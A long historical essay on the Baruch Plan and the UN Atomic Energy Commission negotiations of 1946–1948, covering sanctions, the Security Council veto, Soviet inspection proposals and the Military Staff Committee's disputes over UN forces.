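Baruch presented the American proposal at the opening session of the UN Atomic Energy Commission, telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Baruch's speech preserved most of the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme, including an Authority that would own or manage every dangerous activity. But he said that the public wanted enforceable sanctions, "an international law with teeth in it", and he asked for a treaty that would set penalties for five offences:

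- possessing an atomic bomb illegally, or using one;
- illegally possessing or separating material that could go into a bomb;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or had licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence, or in breach of one.

Most of these offences were the Board's danger signals turned into crimes. A national enrichment plant, for example, had been a warning sign and would now also carry a penalty. Wilful interference was a more awkward offence because it required proof of intent, which the Board had favoured danger signals to avoid. If a rail strike kept ore from leaving one of the Authority's mines, the host government could say it had no control over the strikers, and somebody would have to decide whether to believe it.

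Baruch did not specify the penalties. He said they could be as severe "as the nations may wish" and should be as immediate and certain as possible. He did not indicate whether a country that turned away a geologist would be treated the same as one that dropped a bomb, and in July his delegation listed all five offences as serious threats to the peace. Setting penalties in advance would still have been useful, because governments would have negotiated them before anyone was guilty, and a violator's friends would have found it harder to plead for leniency afterwards.

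He also suggested that the UN could hold individuals responsible on the principles applied at Nuremberg, where American, British, French and Soviet judges were then trying leading Nazis. Trials would avoid Urey's objection to Stassen's plan, which was that an atomic strike would kill people who had no part in the crime. A bomb programme also needs many engineers and officials, some of whom might refuse to take part, or talk to the Authority, if they thought a foreign court might try them.

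But the judges at Nuremberg had defendants to try only because Allied armies had conquered Germany. Baruch gave the Nuremberg idea a single sentence and did not say who would make the arrests. Acheson made a related point that autumn, which Ross recorded for the American delegation to the General Assembly in *Memorandum of Conversation*. Some people thought the world could control atomic energy much as it controlled opium, but Acheson said that opium violators were individuals, who were easy to punish, while atomic violators would be states, which nobody could expect to police themselves.

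Baruch told the Commission that punishment lay "at the very heart of our present security system", and that the Charter allowed it only if all five permanent members agreed. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he said, though he added that he was concerned with the veto only as it affected atomic energy. He did not say what majority would be enough to impose punishment. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, writes that Baruch wanted to remove the veto over inspections as well as sanctions, but in the speech Baruch mentioned only the protection of violators. His delegation later explained that the Authority would make its own administrative decisions, so most inspections would presumably never have come before the Council.

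The United States would give up its weapons only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. It would then stop making bombs, dispose of existing ones "pursuant to the terms of the treaty" and give the Authority everything it knew about production. Acheson's committee had also put giving up the bomb at the end of its timetable, but it had not made American disarmament wait for an agreement on punishment. Under Baruch's plan, other countries would have to accept penalties for making a bomb while the United States could still lawfully make more.

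Reporters asked Truman about the plan six days later. According to the Truman Library (1946), he said Baruch had stated American policy at his direction, and when a reporter raised the veto, Truman endorsed "all the provisions which are in it". Some of his diplomats were less enthusiastic. Doyle (1946), an assistant to the State Department's Counselor, advised Acheson around the end of June to limit the negotiations to the Authority's functions, and thought it unwise "even to branch out to the enforcement problem now".

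### Twelve months

Baruch justified the change in voting mainly by the shortage of time, saying that "the bomb does not wait upon debate". He estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb. Once the basic information was generally known and the Authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one of them might have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner with secret preparation and the right facilities. He admitted that the estimate was rough and depended on how well the Authority designed its plants for safety and how much illegal preparation it could prevent.

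Baruch and the Board both arrived at about a year, but the Board had estimated the time needed to make enough bombs to affect a war, while Baruch estimated the time needed to make the first. He conceded that presumably no nation would start a war with only one. In private he had been gloomier, telling colleagues that the warning might be no more than "3 months to a year". Wu could not find where he got the lower number.

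Baruch's argument for speed is sound, but it doesn't fully support his case against the veto. Suppose that soldiers seize a plant on 1 January and expel the Authority's staff, and everyone knows that day. If the Security Council argues for a month before it votes, eleven months remain on the longer estimate and two on the shorter. Eleven months is ample time for an existing army to fight a war. Two months might be enough for air raids if the aircraft and bases were ready. In either case, the month of debate matters less than whether the forces are ready.

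The veto prevents a decision altogether rather than delaying it, and would do so even if the violator needed ten years. Baruch could therefore have argued for removing it without mentioning the 12 months. Having only 12 months was a reason to keep a force ready to move, but he did not propose one.

His timetable also assumed that other governments would learn of the violation when it happened. At a meeting in August, General Groves said it would not be difficult to hide any of the Oak Ridge processes inside some of America's larger industrial plants. If he was right, a country with large factories could use up most of the year before the Council had anything to vote on.

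### Who would punish

Baruch named no army, air force or commander in the speech. In a July memorandum, his delegation proposed that the Security Council decide how to respond to each violation. The Council still had no forces, so the proposal left open who would carry out its decisions.

Another idea in the same memorandum might have made the Council's vote less important. Article 51 of the Charter recognises a right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs. The delegation said that an atomic attack would obviously qualify, and suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" more broadly, to include certain preliminary steps. If seizing a plant counted as such a step, any group of states could lawfully bomb the plant without waiting for the Council. This would be fast, but it would let each government judge for itself whether its rival had taken the step.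 A mistaken or dishonest judgement would then start a war that looked legal, which the Council's vote was supposed to prevent.

On 22 August, ten weeks after Baruch had demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", his team met the American officers on the UN's Military Staff Committee to ask for their help. According to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946), Hancock admitted that the team's thinking "had not completely jelled" on whether any atomic bombs should exist anywhere. Having none seemed simpler but left open how to deal with a violator, and Baruch said he wanted the officers' advice on this.

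General George Kenney, an airman, thought that the United States should keep a stockpile in trust, available to the Military Staff Committee's force when the Security Council called for it. Eberstadt did not believe that other nations would accept this. If bombs were to remain, he said, the UN force would have to hold them physically, perhaps through a quota turned over to a common pool. He preferred that none remain, which he thought closer to the purposes of the UN. General Lyman Lemnitzer objected that a country would gain more by acquiring and using bombs if no international body had any. Stassen had made much the same argument the previous November. Eberstadt then suggested American trusteeship first, UN possession later and destruction at the end. This would have postponed the disagreement, but Searls liked it, and it fit a plan that already ran in stages.

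Gordon, one of Baruch's advisers, pointed out that the warning period would be very short as long as bombs existed, but that nations would have considerably longer to react if the powers destroyed them all and outlawed possession. Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner answered that the atomic age would make speed of reprisal especially important, and that reprisal would be much quicker and more effective with atomic bombs. Both were right, which made the choice hard. A stockpile gives the enforcers a fast weapon, but a violator could steal it and use it the same day. Without a stockpile, everybody has more time to react, but the enforcers have to fight a conventional war.

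General Charles Cabell raised a compromise in which several powers could each hold some of the components, so that no nation could use the bombs alone, and the Security Council could call in the parts when it needed them. The others objected that a great power could veto the call. Even if a simple majority of the Council could order it, collecting the parts would take time, which defeated the purpose of having bombs available. They did not mention that the violator could be one of the holders.

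The officers also wanted to protect the American arsenal. Turner reminded the meeting that the United States had never definitely committed itself to destroying its bombs, only to disposing of them under the treaty, and he worried that the public believed otherwise. Baruch had given the public reason to believe it by saying near the start of his speech that America stood ready to "proscribe and destroy this instrument". General Matthew Ridgway wanted to keep the bombs until every nation had proved its good faith at every stage. Hancock replied that the United States could not expect to be the only judge of that. Kenney suggested that the Military Staff Committee should certify when other countries had met the conditions. He liked that the committee reported to the Security Council, since this would retain the veto.

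Eberstadt called that a very good idea, at least for certain conditions. The delegation was publicly asking other powers to give up the veto over punishment while it privately considered keeping a veto over its own disarmament. The two cases arguably differ, because a country that delays giving up a lawful weapon is not breaking a promise, but the Soviet government is unlikely to have found that distinction persuasive.

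Turner also expected the Authority to put its main production plants in the territory of the five permanent members, because they were the chief industrial powers. Eberstadt thought that poorer countries would press for power plants as well. But if Turner was right about the production plants, only the five governments with a veto could seize one on their own soil, and the international force would then face one of the strongest armies in the world.

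The meeting ended without any decisions. Hancock asked the officers to send their views on the stages as soon as possible, because the delegation might need specific proposals within three or four weeks.

### Whether the veto mattered

Acheson thought the whole argument about the veto was beside the point. He told Ross on 2 November that no marshal or sheriff could automatically enforce the law against a state. People said there must be an automatic sanction, but Ross recorded Acheson as saying, "There just is not any". Americans were worried about violations by the Soviet Union, not by small countries. Acheson expected that if the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the world would divide almost at once into two blocs and go to war, whether inside the UN or among the treaty's signatories. He thought this was already the position without a treaty. He called talk of enforcement "paper talk" and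 said the peace forces in the Charter would be no good against a major power.

On this view, Baruch had gained nothing by making a difficult negotiation depend on an insoluble problem, because even if he had solved it, the result would still have been war. Acheson said that even Swope was sick of the subject, and that Baruch's staff was trying to get around the problem by reading Article 51 as a duty of self-defence as well as a right. Acheson did not think much of that idea. He said that the United States obviously had to set up some system of enforcement, but should not rely on it too heavily.

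The case for Baruch begins with the difference between a war the Council has authorised and one it has not. Under the Charter, an accused permanent member could veto lawful collective action, and the Joint Chiefs had assumed that the other powers would then act outside a broken UN. Without the veto, they could act in its name. That might matter to a hesitant ally deciding whether to offer bases, or to the American public, whose resolve Hancock doubted. It might also deter violations, since a government planning one could no longer hope that its enemies would disagree about their right to stop it. Leahy's belief in deterrence rested on this kind of certainty.

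How much weight this deserves depends on the violator. If a small country with no powerful friends seizes a plant, the permanent members can agree to punish it, and none of them needs to use the veto. If the violator is the Soviet Union or the United States, Acheson is surely right that a vote would not decide whether there was a war, although it might affect who joined in. But his dismissal of the small powers missed the case where the rule would make the most difference, which Attlee had described to his cabinet. In that case, a great power shields a smaller one. Under the Charter, the protector need only vote no to block punishment. Under Baruch's rule, it would have to let its client be punished or fight a majority of the Council to prevent it, and many governments would hesitate to fight over another country's enrichment plant.

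A rule allowing punishment without a veto would have needed the consent of the states it was meant to restrain, because the Charter's amendment clause lets each permanent member block a change. The American delegation argued that the Charter could stay as it was, because states would freely accept the exception when they signed the atomic treaty. But a government that had broken its promise not to make a bomb could also break its promise not to vote against its punishment, and the other members would have to decide whether to count the vote.

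The United States would also have given up some protection, because Baruch's rule would have allowed the Council to condemn it or to order a punishment that it opposed. At San Francisco the administration had insisted on the veto because it would not let anyone order American forces into an unknown war without American consent, and it did not believe that Congress would either. The practical risk was small, because most members of the Council were friendly and no special agreement yet obliged the United States to supply troops. The Soviet Union could not count on a friendly majority, so the veto was its only protection against being outvoted. Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos whom Summerscales quotes, says that the Soviets already believed the Americans had an unfair advantage in the Council.

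Bernhard Bechhoefer, who had worked on arms control in the State Department, agreed that the proposal left the Charter's veto legally intact. But the postwar settlement rested on unity among the great powers, and he thought the Soviet government took the American demand as an attack on that settlement. He also argued that the demand allowed the Soviets to oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", over voting in the Council rather than over mines, plants and inspectors. Gromyko raised the voting issue within a week of the speech, telling the Commission on 19 June that it should resist any attempt to undermine the unanimity of the great powers.

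## The negotiations in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, 1946–1948

Gromyko brought his own plan to the meeting of 19 June. The three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) would have committed governments never to use atomic weapons, to stop making and keeping them, and to destroy all existing stocks within three months. Making a bomb would be a serious crime against humanity, and each signatory would have six months to pass laws punishing violations severely. Gromyko also wanted the Commission to set up a committee on policing and sanctions. But according to the Department of Energy, he thought governments should consider how to ensure compliance only after the ban was in force.

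The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch would have let the United States keep its bombs until inspection and punishment were working, while Gromyko wanted it to destroy them before anyone had agreed how to inspect a plant in the Soviet Union.

Most of the twelve members preferred the American order. A secret cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), reports that Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico spoke in Baruch's favour that day. Britain approved of penalties and said it would suggest changes to the American plan rather than offer a rival one. Canada supported Baruch on the veto, but advised the Commission not to worry too much about procedure until members had agreed on what any agency would need to exist.

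### A ban without inspectors

The delegates argued through July and early August at the Henry Hudson Hotel in New York. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) includes their minutes. Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, said that governments had been banning weapons for centuries with little success, citing examples from an 1868 declaration on explosive projectiles to the submarine rules of 1930. He expected an atomic ban to do no better, because a government that feared sudden destruction would want to strike first. General Andrew McNaughton of Canada acknowledged that fear of retaliation had sometimes stopped countries from using outlawed weapons, but he did not think it could enforce an atomic ban.

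Gromyko found it hard to deny the history, but he replied that governments were now building their relations on more solid foundations, and that only a genuine desire to cooperate could guarantee any agreement, including the Charter. He was right that no treaty can hold a great power that no longer wants it. But a government asks for inspectors because it does not know whether the other side's desire is genuine, and Gromyko offered no way to find out.

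Luis Padilla Nervo of Mexico pointed out the main weakness of relying on national punishment. A government could prosecute a private firm that made bombs, but it would neither prosecute nor report itself for making them. Gromyko answered that the Security Council could then impose sanctions, including armed force. Van Kleffens asked how the Council would learn of the violation, investigate it and act in time. Gromyko said that a list of criteria for aggression had been deliberately left out of the Charter and that the Council would judge each case on the information available, but his draft did not assign anyone to collect that information.

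The Australian delegate, Ralph Harry, raised a practical problem with destroying the bombs. Exploding them would waste fissionable material that could be useful in peacetime, while scrapping only the casing and detonators would leave the material ready for another bomb. Someone would have to take charge of it. Gromyko called this a technical question that could wait until everyone had agreed to destroy the stocks. He also said that people exaggerated the importance of inspection. In his view, it could not guarantee peace and would violate the sovereignty of states.

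### Gromyko's defence of the veto

Gromyko argued that the Charter already gave the Security Council full power over atomic weapons, because they were a matter of peace and security. A separate authority doing the same work would create a "dualism harmful to the whole system of the United Nations". He also thought that weakening the unanimity of the great powers might be fatal, since their joint action was the main means of stopping an aggressor.

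Gromyko's most effective criticism concerned the American memorandum of July, which divided decisions into three groups. The Authority would make final decisions on administrative matters. It would also rule on minor breaches, subject to review by another body, and the Security Council would enforce the result. Serious offences that threatened the peace would go to the Council itself. Gromyko noticed that the Authority would decide which group a case belonged to, and that the Council would treat serious cases as procedural. Under the Charter, any seven members could settle a procedural matter, so treating serious cases this way would have removed the veto without an amendment. A decision to bomb an enrichment plant does not seem procedural, and the Commission did not adopt the idea in its recommendations.

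Herbert Evatt, the Australian foreign minister, who chaired the first talks, tried to narrow the dispute. He said that the Security Council dealt with threats to the peace, and that a company breaking the mining rules for profit was not such a threat. Most of the Authority's work would therefore never reach the Council, and no treaty could override the Council's powers in the cases that did. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the Communist physicist who spoke for France, agreed with him about the Council's role. Evatt opposed any special voting system inside the Authority and believed the Americans were not asking to change voting in the Council. Eberstadt confirmed that they were not, but added that they did want to stop violators from escaping punishment. Evatt had shown that the veto need not interfere with inspection, but he had not explained how to keep it from blocking punishment.

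Gromyko also objected that the plan would declare atomic energy an international matter and so cancel the Charter's protection of domestic affairs. Van Kleffens replied that every treaty limits what a state may do, and that a state remains sovereign if it accepts the limit voluntarily. On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American proposals in their existing form, as a whole and in separate parts.

The French ambassador, Alexandre Parodi, feared that the Commission was hurrying into deadlock. He suggested asking the scientists whether effective control was possible and how extensive it would have to be, since the answer would affect how much sovereignty states would have to give up. On 26 September, all twelve scientific delegates accepted a report that found no scientific reason to think effective control impossible. The Soviet delegate added that most of its conclusions were hypothetical because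 the information was limited. McNaughton then proposed that the Commission study diversion of material, secret plants and seizure separately, at each stage from the mine onwards. The French and Canadian approach kept the talks useful through the autumn but postponed the question of force.

### What Moscow was deciding

Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist and scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, thought its position was weak. On 12 October he wrote to Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov and Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the bomb programme, complaining that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, discusses the letter and other documents, including cables from Stalin's personal files.

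The cables show that the Soviet position on inspection changed quickly. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov reported from New York that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for not mentioning control. He suggested adding permanent international control under the Security Council, with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later, asking only that the inspectors for atomic energy be separate from those for general disarmament, because atomic control would be permanent.

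In July Gromyko told the Commission that inspection would violate state sovereignty. By November Stalin had accepted inspectors, apparently because opposing them looked bad. Moscow therefore treated sovereignty as less of a fixed principle than Gromyko had suggested, at least when choosing what to propose. In early December Molotov said publicly that the veto would not affect the daily work of the control commissions. The General Assembly then unanimously approved a resolution that used much of Molotov's wording and called for control and inspection within the framework of the Security Council.

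Stalin may not have been willing to give up the bomb. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow on 25 December 1946, five days before the Commission voted on its first report. Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. They also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, so it made sense for them to criticise Baruch while offering a coherent alternative. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

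Gromyko's recollection deserves some caution, because he gave it as an old man defending a policy he had carried out, and his son published it in 2009. But it fits the timing of the bomb programme, and nothing in the cables contradicts it. They deal with wording, tactics and the American reaction, and Holloway reports no discussion in them of stopping Soviet work on the bomb.

The Soviet bomb programme alone does not prove that the Soviet offer was dishonest, since the United States was also making bombs while it negotiated. In January 1947, days after voting for the Commission's first report, Britain secretly decided to build one too. A government that doubts the talks will succeed has a reason to keep working on a bomb in case they fail. But Moscow would have given up very little under the Soviet draft, which would have disarmed the United States within three months and given inspectors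 no right to look for a Soviet programme that Moscow had not acknowledged.

### The first report

Baruch wanted a vote before the end of the year, when Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands would leave the Commission. On 5 December he submitted text for the Commission's findings and recommendations. Gromyko sent the text to Moscow on 16 December (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). The next day he stopped taking part in the discussions, saying he needed more time to study it. According to a press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, he returned for the closing debate and spoke first, in English instead of his usual Russian, and gave each delegation a copy of his remarks.

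The Commission adopted the report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the Wilson Center. The Polish delegate had said there was no point in adopting any report until the permanent members agreed on principles. The Commission decided by simple majority, so the abstentions did not block the report, but it went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

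The majority followed Baruch on violations. They wanted a treaty to set out how a violation would be established, which violations were international crimes, and what punishments individuals and nations would face. The process should be "swift and certain". The agency would report serious violations immediately to the signatories, the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Commission also repeated the American point that a violation might be grave enough to justify self-defence, but it did not say how grave, and it named no punishment for any offence.

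The guards that the UN Atomic Energy Commission had in mind were little more than watchmen, who would help inspectors at mines, refineries and chemical plants prevent theft or diversion of material. Enrichment plants and the chemical plants that extract plutonium needed stricter control, because nobody could yet account for material accurately enough to show that none was missing. The international control agency would have to appoint the managers of those plants. The Commission admitted that no technical measure was likely to prevent seizure by a country determined on aggression.

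The Commission had made only a preliminary study of seizure. Like the Acheson-Lilienthal board, its scientists had suggested spreading plants and stocks widely and keeping stocks small. The scientists' only stated aim was to limit what a single seizure would yield, and they did not mention a strategic balance. The agency itself would store and transport all enriched or pure material.

The Commission's chapter on seizure listed, for later study, the new idea of damaging or destroying the plants before anyone could seize them. This would be much quicker than sending an army. But the staff would have to wreck a plant while surrounded by the host country's soldiers, perhaps because of a rumour. Few governments would welcome a plant that foreigners had prepared for demolition. The delegates did not discuss who would give the order.

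### "By veto or otherwise"

The clause on the veto caused the most trouble in the final days. The drafting committee's chairman noted that members could not agree on the words "by veto or otherwise", but the full Commission adopted them. Under the clause, once a treaty had defined the crimes and punishments, there would be no legal right "by 'veto' or otherwise" to protect a wilful violator from the consequences. The next paragraph explained that the punishments would be useless if a state that had voluntarily signed the treaty could veto them.

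Like Baruch's rule, the clause would also have stopped a permanent member from shielding a smaller state. If the treaty prescribed a blockade, a permanent member that had signed the treaty would have had no legal right to veto the blockade.

The clause forbade one state to obstruct the others, but it did not appoint a commander or require any government to supply forces. It also did not say whether the Security Council, the agency or the signatories should order the punishment. The agency would report a violation to the states, the Security Council and the General Assembly, and each might wait for the others to act. The General Assembly could recommend action but not compel it, and the Council still had no forces of its own.

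As in Baruch's list of offences, the word "wilful" meant that someone would have to judge a government's intent. The Commission called for "judicial or other processes" to determine violations but did not specify which. Even if a great power could not veto its punishment, it could therefore still dispute the finding of a violation.

### The Soviet inspection proposals of 1947

In March 1947 the Security Council sent the report back to the Commission and asked for another. That month Gromyko told the Council that the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of the majority in a control agency. This was probably the most candid reason he gave for opposing international ownership. An agency with a Western majority could have decided where to put power plants and how much fuel to give them. The veto would not have helped Moscow, because these decisions would never have reached the Council.

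On 11 June he presented a plan for inspection. An International Control Commission, within the framework of the Security Council, would have its own inspectors, who would periodically visit mines and plants, check accounts and stocks, and ask governments for explanations. If they suspected a violation, they could carry out a special investigation. The commission could recommend measures against a violator, but the Council would decide on them, subject to the veto. Governments would keep their mines and plants, and the ban on atomic weapons would remain a separate convention that had to come first.

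In July 1946 Gromyko had treated inspection as a violation of sovereignty. He later made a substantial concession by accepting foreign inspectors at every stage from the mine to the reactor, but he hardly moved on the order of events, ownership or punishment. The Acheson-Lilienthal board had already rejected a similar arrangement.

The Commission's own findings also counted against periodic visits. Suppose an enrichment plant handles 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235 in a year, and the accounts may be wrong by 5 per cent. An inspector who arrives every few months and finds 50 kilograms missing, roughly the amount in the Hiroshima bomb, cannot tell whether it is stuck in the pipes or has been diverted to a weapon. A resident manager with authority over the plant would have a better chance of noticing a diversion, though better accounting could later weaken this argument.

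Secret plants were a more serious problem. The Commission had concluded that inspectors would find it almost impossible to detect a hidden bomb workshop, and that they had to stop unauthorised material from accumulating. This meant surveying the country from the air and on the ground. When the experts took up such surveys in 1946, the Soviet delegate, Professor Aleksandrov, refused to join the discussion, saying that the surveys had more to do with economic and other matters than with atomic energy. Special investigations would therefore have depended on grounds for suspicion that inspectors had few ways of finding.

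Britain treated the Soviet plan as worth exploring and sent Gromyko written questions about it that summer. His answers did not satisfy the majority. In April 1948 Britain, Canada, China and France jointly argued that the proposals ignored what the Commission had learned about the technology, and the working committee rejected them by nine votes to two. Moscow might have been willing to negotiate better inspection, since it had already changed its position once. But the majority now had a detailed plan of its own, and there is little sign that it sought a compromise.

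### The last two reports

The Commission adopted a plan for an international atomic agency in its second report, on 11 September 1947, by ten votes to one, with the Soviet Union against and Poland abstaining. In its first report, the Commission had said that the agency need not own mines or ore still in the ground. Under the second, the agency would own uranium and thorium as soon as miners had extracted them, and it would own and run every plant that handled dangerous amounts of nuclear fuel. The Commission also worked out rules for inspections, including when the agency would need a warrant.

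The second report was more definite than the first about where plants and stockpiles would be placed. The treaty would set quotas and principles for distributing them among countries, so that the agency's majority could not decide as it liked. This partly answered Gromyko's complaint, though governments would still have had to negotiate the figures. Moscow was not persuaded, and in a directive of November 1948, which the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* summarises, it told delegates that quotas were no use without a ban on atomic weapons.

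The second report did not settle how to punish a violation. The majority had spent the year deciding what the agency would own, which mattered for preventing cheating, but still relied on the first report's general clauses for what would happen if prevention failed. This order made sense because delegates could not sensibly set a penalty for interfering with the agency until they knew what it would do. However, they never tested whether the ten governments that agreed on ownership would also agree to use force to uphold it.

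The Commission's third report, adopted on 17 May 1948, was mainly an explanation of the deadlock in the negotiations. It provided for no sanctions and no force to protect the plants. Nine members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Ukraine, which had replaced Poland, voted against. The majority said that more detailed drafting would serve no practical purpose because the Soviet Union would not accept even the technical essentials of control. In a statement that the United Nations printed, the Soviet delegation offered to explain the "real reasons" for the failure. It described the Commission's task as prohibition together with control, as part of a general reduction of armaments.

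The majority recommended suspending the talks until the General Assembly, or the governments that had sponsored the Commission, saw some basis for agreement. On 22 June the United States asked the Security Council to approve all three reports. Nine of the Council's eleven members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union vetoed the resolution.

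## The failed agreements on Security Council forces, 1946–1948

While the UN Atomic Energy Commission argued over who should own uranium, the Military Staff Committee was trying to design the forces that would have had to enforce any atomic treaty. The Security Council had assigned this work on 16 February 1946 by asking the committee to study Article 43 of the Charter from a military point of view. Little happened until the autumn. In December the General Assembly asked the Council to speed up this work, in the same disarmament resolution that took up Molotov's wording on inspection. In February 1947 the Council told the committee to recommend basic principles by 30 April.

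The committee met the deadline with a report of 41 articles, which the United Nations study of Article 43 reprints along with each delegation's position. The five delegations agreed on 25 articles. The Soviet Union accepted two more, Articles 7 and 8 on the total size of the force, only if the others gave way on Article 11. The remaining 14 were in dispute. On nine of those, the Soviet Union disagreed with Britain, China, France and the United States. On two more, about bases and peacetime locations, France had its own text, which was much closer to the American position than to the Soviet one. The last three divided the delegations differently. For example, France sided with the Soviet Union over supplies and with Britain over how many senior commanders the force should have.

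### The agreed design

If Britain had promised the Council an infantry division under the agreed articles, it would have been an ordinary division of the British army, one of the best trained and equipped. Britain would have commanded it until the Council called for it, and kept it ready to fight, or able to get ready within a time limit set in the special agreement, with reserves of men, ammunition and spare parts. Only the Council could have called it out, subject to the veto, and only for as long as the task required. The division would then have come under the Council's control, with the Military Staff Committee directing strategy. A British general would still have commanded it under British military discipline, and could have communicated directly with London "on all matters". Britain would also have continued to supply it.

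The permanent members would have provided most of the force at first. Other countries would have added units later, or offered facilities if they had no troops to spare. Article 13 barred anyone from urging a country to enlarge its forces or create a new branch in order to contribute.

At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1947), the Brazilian delegate, Muniz, called the result "a borrowed power". He thought that even a well-organised international force would dwindle without national industry behind it. This was a good argument for national contingents, because a separate UN air force of the kind Stassen had proposed would have had to buy its bombers and spare parts from governments it might one day have to fight.

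The general's ability to communicate directly with his government was a more serious weakness. If he disliked an order, he could ask his government whether to obey it, and a government with ties to the target state could tell him to wait. Johnson, the American delegate, told the Council that the last war had shown how much stronger two or more nations could become by combining their forces, but those allies had agreed on whom they were fighting. A coalition formed by a Council vote might have included members who cared about the result to very different degrees.

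Under Article 19, the Council was to use the force, whenever possible, early enough to forestall a breach of the peace. This suited atomic control, since a danger signal such as the seizure of an enrichment plant would come months before a bomb was ready. A force of ready contingents might have allowed the Council to act in those months, provided that no permanent member vetoed it.

The delegations had also agreed to keep the force fairly small. They reasoned in Article 5 that any decision to use it would carry great moral weight and potential power, which should influence its size. Fernand van Langenhove of Belgium told the Council on 4 June that it did not need large forces, because a decision to use force required the agreement of all five permanent members and very few states would dare to defy all five. It followed that the force was not meant for use against a great power. In the UN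 Security Council's *Hundred and Thirty-Eighth Meeting* (1947), he said this excluded the wars that were "the only ones likely to break the peace of the world".

Muniz agreed that the veto left the force usable only against smaller powers. He added that abolishing the veto would not solve this, because a major power could refuse to help build a force that might act against it. This was a practical objection to Baruch's plan for punishment without a veto. If the permanent members supplied most of the troops and one of them was the violator, its contingent would be missing or fighting for the other side, and the remaining members would have to fight a great power with a force designed for smaller opponents.

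### Equal or comparable contributions

Article 11 covered what each permanent member would contribute. The Soviet Union wanted all five to supply forces of equal strength and composition, meaning the same number of land, sea and air forces from each. The other four wanted contributions that were "comparable" overall but might differ widely in each branch.

Gromyko defended the Soviet text on 6 June in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Thirty-Ninth Meeting* (1947). He argued that the Charter gave the five powers a special responsibility for peace and an equal position in carrying it out, so none should have a privileged place in the force. If one country supplied mainly aircraft, another ships and another soldiers, he said, some would dominate, and powerful states might use the force for their own purposes.

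Johnson said the UN needed a force that could bring the greatest possible strength to any trouble spot in the shortest time, rather than one that defended fixed fortifications like France's Maginot Line. Such a force would require long-range aircraft, carriers and troops trained to land from the sea. If only some of the permanent members had these, he argued, those members should supply most of them, and the others should make up the difference with other forces or with facilities.

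An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice mattered. Suppose the five powers could spare the following for the UN.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China | All five together | Largest force with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions | 10 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 25 |
| Bombers | 600 | 200 | 200 | 50 | 10 | 1,060 | 50 |
| Aircraft carriers | 8 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 13 | 0 |

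If every country has to give the same number of bombers, none can give more than the country with the fewest to spare. If China can spare only ten, each of the five countries gives ten and the force has fifty, even if the United States alone could have sent 600. The limit applies separately to each branch, and different countries may set it. In this example, Britain and France limit the number of divisions, while China limits the number of bombers. Neither the Soviet Union nor China actually had an aircraft carrier in 1947, so strict equality would have left the UN without any.

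Article 13, which everyone had accepted, made this limit hard to raise because under it nobody could urge China to build bombers or the Soviet Union to build carriers for the UN.

Muniz raised this problem in the Council on 10 June, saying that equality would reduce the great powers' air and sea contributions to the level of the weakest. He accused the Soviet side of sacrificing an effective force to "a superficial consideration of prestige". Gromyko had already rejected the argument that equality would weaken the force on 6 June, saying that equality and effectiveness were different things and did not conflict. Why equal forces should be less effective, he said, "remains the secret of those who present such a strange argument". The reason was that a force made up of equal shares would have little of whatever any one member lacked.

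Gromyko had a better answer in the second sentence of the Soviet text, which let the Council make exceptions at a permanent member's request. In the example, if the Council excused China from sending bombers, the other four could send fifty each, or 200 in total. If it excused France as well, the remaining three could send 600 between them. With enough exceptions, the Soviet rule would have produced quite a capable force. But each exception needed a special decision of the Council, which any permanent member could presumably veto. The Soviet Union could therefore have limited how far the American air contribution rose above its own.

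He also argued that the force could be small, so that even the weaker powers would have little trouble contributing equally. Germany and Japan had been the main aggressors, and the Allies now controlled them. The General Assembly had just called for a general reduction of armaments, and large UN contingents would give governments a legal reason to keep large armies. Muniz thought the force had to come before disarmament, because countries would disarm only when the UN was strong enough to protect them.

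Historians disagree about whether Moscow chose equality to keep the force small. Geib (1974), in *The Origins of the Soviet-American Conflict Over United Nations Peacekeeping*, thinks this may have been one consideration, but that the Soviet Union mainly wanted to protect its freedom of action. The speeches fit that reading. Gromyko could also point to the Charter's equal treatment of the five powers, although the Charter does not mention equal numbers of aircraft.

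His fear that a powerful state would take over the force is less convincing when applied to its official operations, because the Soviet Union could veto any of them. The United States could too, so providing most of the bombers would have added little to its power to stop an operation, though it would have given American officers more influence over how to conduct one. The danger was greater when the Council was not using the force. Article 36 left every contingent under national command until the Council called for it, so Moscow cared a great deal about where American squadrons promised to the UN would be stationed.

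### Bases and peacetime locations

The United States, Britain and China wanted each special agreement to include a general guarantee that UN forces could cross a member's territory and use whatever available bases they needed. The details could go in the same agreement or a later one. France wanted the agreements to list specific bases, with more added by further agreements if an operation required them. The Soviet text for Article 26 provided only for assistance and facilities, including rights of passage, and left the duration and other conditions to a specific agreement with the country concerned.

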